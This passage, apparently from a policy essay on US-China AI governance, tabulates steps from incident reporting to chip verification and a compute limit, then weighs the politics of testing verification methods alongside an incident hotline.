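| Agree which incidents to report to each other | Technical staff; domestic reports would help | Yes |
| Test verification methods | Equipment and a small number of chips | Yes |
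| Declare chips and training runs | Domestic records and a way to check them | Partly |
| Agree on a limit | Tested verification, and two governments that want a limit | No |

The objection to working in parallel is political. Some officials may accept the incident hotline because it does not lead to further agreements. If American engineers began testing ways to monitor Chinese chips in the same month, Beijing might suspect that the hotline was a cover for inspections, and opponents of limits in Washington might turn against it too. Starting the tests unofficially, or in each country separately, as Daley suggests, would reduce this problem. The diplomats setting up the hotline could then keep the tests off their agenda, and either government could disown a test that went badly without giving up the hotline.
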